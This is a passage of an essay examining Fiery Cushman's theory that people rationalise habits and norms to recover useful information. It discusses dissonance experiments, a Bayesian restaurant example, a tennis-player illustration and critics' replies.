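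Once she believes this, experience may not correct her. If she always washes after touching a door handle and never falls ill, she can't tell whether washing protected her or the handle was harmless. Gillan and Sahakian cite research suggesting that mistaken beliefs about a threat can't fade while people keep avoiding it.

This last point doesn't require the habit to come first. *An Integrative Model for Understanding Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes a rival view that compulsions merely preserve mistaken beliefs patients already had. It also describes experiments where healthy people checked things repeatedly and came to distrust their memory. Those who did this for a week reported more intrusive thoughts than people who weren't asked to check anything. Compulsive behaviour can apparently produce some of the thoughts that go with it. But these people knew they were checking because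 an experimenter had told them to, so their intrusive thoughts may have had nothing to do with explaining a habit.

The patients' remarks are also about shocks in a laboratory, so they don't show that someone's twenty-year fear of contamination began as an explanation for washing. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before the disorder develops and see whether the habit or the fear appears first. The proposal also doesn't require unusually strong habits. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* notes that compulsions could also result from weak goal-directed control, which would still leave the patient with behaviour to explain.

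### How much do people change their minds?

A patient may wrongly say that she washes because of a fear, and then actually develop that fear. Cushman's theory depends on her developing it, because an explanation that a person gives and then forgets won't affect her later plans.

Jack Brehm developed the usual test in 1956. People rate several household items, then choose between two they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they tend to rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. They are also more likely to choose the same item again, which suggests that their preferences have changed as well as their ratings. But ratings are rough, and someone who gave both items the same score may have liked the toaster slightly more all along, in which case her choice revealed that preference instead of creating it.

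Tali Sharot and colleagues removed this problem in 2010. They told people that two nonsense words contained hidden information about two holiday destinations, and that clicking on one would reveal an unconscious choice, but they had assigned the destinations at random. People who thought they had chosen Greece over Thailand came to like Greece slightly more.

In Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's even better-known experiment of 1959, participants did a tedious task and then told the next person that it was enjoyable, for either $1 or $20. Those who were paid only $1, and so had little excuse for the lie, later rated the task as more enjoyable. Stafford calculated the size of the effects in all three experiments.

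| Experiment | What people rated | Average effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehm | Household items | 0.9 on an 8-point scale | About 11% |
| Festinger and Carlsmith | A tedious task | 1.4 on an 11-point scale | About 13% |
| Sharot and colleagues | Holiday destinations | 0.07 on a 6-point scale | About 1% |

Stafford doesn't deny that people rationalise, but he thinks psychologists have greatly exaggerated the evidence for it. That evidence consists of small shifts in ratings at a single time, and we can learn little from them about whether an invented reason lasts. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer add that Sharot's study didn't record whether participants had invented any beliefs or desires to explain their supposed choice.

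Cushman replies that such experiments should produce small effects. Researchers trick people into a choice that reflects nothing about them so that they can be sure what caused it, and a sensible person will learn little from such a choice. But in his example, someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece without knowing why may well discover something by trying to explain it.

The reply is reasonable, but it removes much of the support he had taken from these experiments. If they are poor tests of useful rationalisation, they can't show that it is common. Researchers could still test his theory, which predicts that people will change their minds more when an action reflects long experience than when it seems to be a matter of chance.

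### Cushman's argument

Theories such as cognitive dissonance explain how people come to rationalise, but not why they evolved to do it. Cushman compares them to the theory that people eat because they feel hungry, which is true but doesn't mention that food keeps them alive. His own explanation has four steps:

1. Habits, instincts and social norms influence what people do without any reasoning about results.
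2. Learning, evolution and culture have shaped these influences, so the actions they produce are usually good ones.
3. An action of this kind is therefore evidence about the world. There is probably some true belief and some useful desire that would have recommended it.
4. A person who works out this belief and desire, and adopts them, gives her planning information that it didn't have before.

One of Cushman's examples is a taboo in Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafood, most of which contains toxins that are especially dangerous to babies. A woman who avoids it only because everyone else does might conclude that it is harmful. That isn't why she avoided it, but her new belief about the seafood is mostly true. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of the women in the original study already believed the seafood was harmful.

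The taboo already keeps her from eating the seafood while she is pregnant or nursing. Once she believes the seafood is poisonous, she can also work out that she shouldn't give it to a sick relative. In the same way, rationalising a habit could help a person in situations the habit doesn't cover.

The inference works like inverse reinforcement learning, with the person observing her own behaviour. In its simplest form, it follows Bayes' rule:

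P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The left-hand side is how probable a belief is, given what the person did. It is proportional (∝) to how likely she would be to act that way if the belief were true, multiplied by how probable the belief was beforehand. The second factor excludes silly explanations. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain this by supposing that snakes fire crossbows, but she already has good reason to think they don't.

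Suppose a man notices that he always walks past a certain restaurant and can't remember why. He thinks one restaurant in five serves bad food, and he would avoid a bad one 90 per cent of the time. His conclusion should depend on how often he would avoid a good one.

| How he interprets his behaviour | Chance of avoiding a good restaurant | Probability that this one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| He must have had a reason | 5% | 82% |
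| It is a habit that often follows a bad meal | 30% | 43% |
| He walks past most restaurants from habit | 80% | 22% |

In the second row, for example, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.43. If this row describes him correctly, his habit is useful evidence, since it roughly doubles the probability that the food is bad. But if he treats his behaviour as the result of reasoning, as Cushman thinks people do, he will be 82 per cent sure that the food is bad. The fiction shifts his belief in the right direction but makes him overconfident. If the third row is correct, his habit is almost no evidence about the food, and the fiction misleads him.

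### What could planning learn from a habit?

Cushman recognises that habits present a special difficulty for his theory. An instinct or a social norm can reflect the experience of other people or earlier generations, but a habit reflects only the person's own experience. She could have learned from that experience directly through planning, and habit and planning use the same rewards. Someone who habitually eats cake might explain that she likes cake, but she presumably found that out when she first tasted it.

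His first answer is that people forget. We often remember liking a book or distrusting a colleague without remembering why, and a cached value can outlast the memories that produced it. People may also never have noticed the relevant fact, since habits and beliefs depend on different kinds of learning. Either could explain why the man at the restaurant can learn something from the fact that he walked there.

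Desires are a harder case, and Cushman's argument relies on the difficulty of planning far ahead. A chess player wants checkmate but can't calculate every sequence of moves that might lead to it. Habit learning strengthens the tendency to repeat moves that came before a win, so it may give a good estimate of a move's worth when planning can't.

People divide long sequences of actions into subgoals. To make coffee, for instance, they grind the beans, find a filter and heat the water. Discovering which subgoals are worth having is hard, and Cushman thinks that habits can help. In his example, a tennis player habitually rushes to the net after serving. If someone asks her why, she might say that she wanted to gain an advantage while her opponent was off balance. She already wanted to win the point, and her habit already gave a high value to rushing the net. The explanation adds a new subgoal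 that she can use when she plans.

This answer works best if the habit stores a value, or if the player's successes at least decided which actions she repeated. Evidence that repetition alone can strengthen a habit is therefore a problem for it. In Collins's experiment, some people kept returning to one wrong key. If they had inferred that it must have worked before, they would have been wrong. Cushman accepts that some habits store only a response, and thinks they can exist alongside habits that store a value. But if someone planned a response and then repeated it until it became automatic, the habit may contain only information that was already available when she planned it.

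### Do people need to invent reasons for habits?

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, the philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach argue that he gives no example of a habit that anyone would rationalise. If a habit suits the situation, they say, the person already has a belief and desire that support it, so she doesn't need to invent any. If it doesn't, as when someone switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, they think she will admit the mistake by saying "I forgot the baby was sleeping" rather than invent a reason.

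They think the cake eater is no better an example. If he sees no reason to stop eating cake, he has nothing to rationalise. If he sees one but carries on, he is acting against his own judgement, which philosophers generally regard as intentional action rather than mere habit.

Cushman replies that Berthelette and Kalbach seem to assume that every habit began as a reasoned action. Some did, but people can also learn the value of an action from reward without any belief about how it works. The tennis player may have started rushing the net by accident and kept doing it because she won points. She has always wanted to win, but she may never have believed that getting to the net early would help her do so.

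The first half of the objection has another weakness. A person who wants light might have flipped the switch even without that desire, so citing it may give a false explanation. But Berthelette and Kalbach could correctly answer that she has learned nothing new by giving that explanation.

They are more convincing about obvious slips. Cushman expects that people won't adopt a new belief when they can easily dismiss an action as a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will probably not decide that rubber snakes are dangerous. His theory therefore applies mainly to habits that usually work and whose benefits the person doesn't fully understand, which may be a fairly small group.

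### The tennis player in two seasons

The tennis player's case shows how an invented aim can help and how it can keep a bad habit going. Suppose that in her first season she wins 60 per cent of points when she rushes the net and 50 per cent when she stays back. Out of habit, she rushes only after her own serve. Once she aims to reach the net while her opponent is off balance, she can also rush when her opponent hits a weak shot in the middle of a rally. If this happens 20 times in a match, and rushing raises her chance of winning each of those points from 50 to 60 per cent, she wins on average two more points per match than she would from the habit alone.

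By the second season, her opponents have learned to lob the ball over her head. She now wins only 40 per cent of points at the net, but still 50 per cent when she stays back. If reaching the net is only a means to winning, she can drop the aim as soon as she hears about the lobs. Even without planning, given a learning rate of 0.1 and average luck, the cached value of rushing would fall from 0.6 to below 0.5 after seven attempts.

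But she may have come to think of herself as someone who attacks, and to want to be at the net for its own sake. Suppose being there is now worth 0.15 of a point to her. When she plans, she then values rushing at 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, compared with 0.50 for staying back, so she keeps rushing even though she knows it wins her ten fewer points in every hundred on her serve. Experience won't change this, because her cached value for rushing is learned from the same rewards and will also settle at about 0.55.

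If she would rather play attractively than win, she may not be making a mistake, since she now gets something she wants. But if she took up that aim only because she assumed her habit served winning, she has turned a useful means into an end and can no longer notice that it has stopped working. Cushman makes the related point that when people come to find following a social norm rewarding in itself, the change is especially lasting, because rewards are harder to revise than cached values and influence both habit and planning.

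How often people face the second kind of case depends partly on how quickly they learn that a habit has stopped working. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg note that someone who drives to work every day gets plenty of feedback and will eventually adjust after moving to another city. Saving for retirement is different, because people do it once and learn the result decades later. A worker might copy older colleagues who save little, and then invent a justification, without realising that their pension is more generous than his. Cushman agrees that habits and norms probably go out of date faster now than they did when people evolved to rationalise.

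### Excuses and reputation

Much of what people ordinarily call rationalisation doesn't start from a useful habit. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If he believes this, he may not see that he is about to lose his marriage. D'Cruz argues that people need accurate beliefs to plan well, so a person who believes many flattering falsehoods will fail by her own standards.

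In his reply, Cushman accepts that he should have distinguished two kinds of rationalisation. One is self-serving and makes a person's behaviour look better than it was. The other, which he calls self-benefitting, recovers information from habits, norms and instincts. He leaves open whether the same mental process produces both. He also thinks that psychologists have mostly looked for harmful cases, such as people who justify violence, and have seldom asked whether someone who invents a generous motive for giving to charity then gives more.

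The distinction clarifies his theory but makes it harder to say whether rationalising is good for people on the whole. The husband can't tell by introspection which kind of rationalising he is doing. If one process produces both kinds, whether it does more good than harm depends on how often each kind occurs and how much it helps or harms, and nobody has measured this.

Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that people rationalise mainly to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people feel less dissonance about actions that nobody else knows of. In another study, people in Hong Kong were more likely to choose a compromise option when asked to justify their decision, while people in the United States were less likely to, in line with what each culture admires. Altay and Mercier can also explain why people stick to the reasons they give. If someone tells her friends that she left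 a party early because she values sleep, and then stays out until three the next night, they will think less of her.

This account probably explains much rationalisation, but it fits some of the evidence less well. People in Mazar and Wood's research overlooked habit even when they had an incentive to be accurate, and also when they were explaining someone else's behaviour. Cushman also cites studies in which people came to prefer things they couldn't remember choosing, and in which monkeys showed a similar change after making a choice. Monkeys aren't defending their reasons to anyone, but a monkey whose liking for a sweet has changed hasn't necessarily invented a reason.

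Cushman thinks the social benefits can add to his own explanation. Suppose someone habitually eats a certain kind of biscuit and recommends it to a friend who is allergic to peanuts. Just saying "Eat these" could be dangerous, but if the person says "I eat these because I love the peanuts in them", the friend will know to avoid them. Giving a reason for a habit lets people pass on what they have learned to someone in different circumstances.

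### Do invented reasons affect what people do next?

Tierney and Uhlmann, in *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, point to studies that followed people over time and found that their stated attitudes predicted their later behaviour far better than their behaviour predicted their later attitudes. If people constantly adjusted their beliefs and desires to match what they had done, one would expect past behaviour to predict later attitudes better than it does.

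Cushman answers that rationalisation is supposed to improve reasoning, not replace it, so his theory is consistent with people usually acting on their attitudes. He compares rationalisation to sleep, which helps people do things while they are awake. This is a fair reply to the claim that rationalisation must be unimportant if reasoning is common, but it doesn't explain why past behaviour has so little effect on attitudes if people regularly learn from what they have done. A better answer might be that the studies covered behaviour in general, while the theory predicts an effect mainly for habits whose benefits people don't understand. Averaging over many kinds of behaviour could hide that effect.

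Some evidence suggests that an invented reason can influence later judgements. Tierney and Uhlmann describe an experiment in which people considered whether to sacrifice someone to save others. The victim's race affected whether they said that results matter most or that some acts are always wrong. They then applied the same principle to a second case, in which the victim's race was different. As Cushman's theory requires, they kept using a principle they had adopted to suit one judgement, but it came from a bias that most of them would presumably have rejected. In another study, people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more against women and considered themselves more objective.

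Cushman's best evidence that inventing reasons helps people comes from Wim De Neys's research on a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but some immediately give the correct answer, 5 cents. Often they can't say at first why it is correct, but they find a sound explanation after a moment's thought. Anyone can check that explanation with arithmetic, but the tennis player has no such way to check her account of why she rushes the net.

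A more direct test would start with a habit that works for a reason people haven't noticed. Experimenters could train people to avoid one of several routes through a virtual maze, on which a subtle sound always comes before a delay. They could then ask half the participants to explain their behaviour, and put everyone in a new maze with different routes and the same sound. If Cushman is right, those who had explained their habit should do better in the new maze. Experimenters could then remove the delays and see whether those who had explained their habit took longer to stop avoiding the sound.
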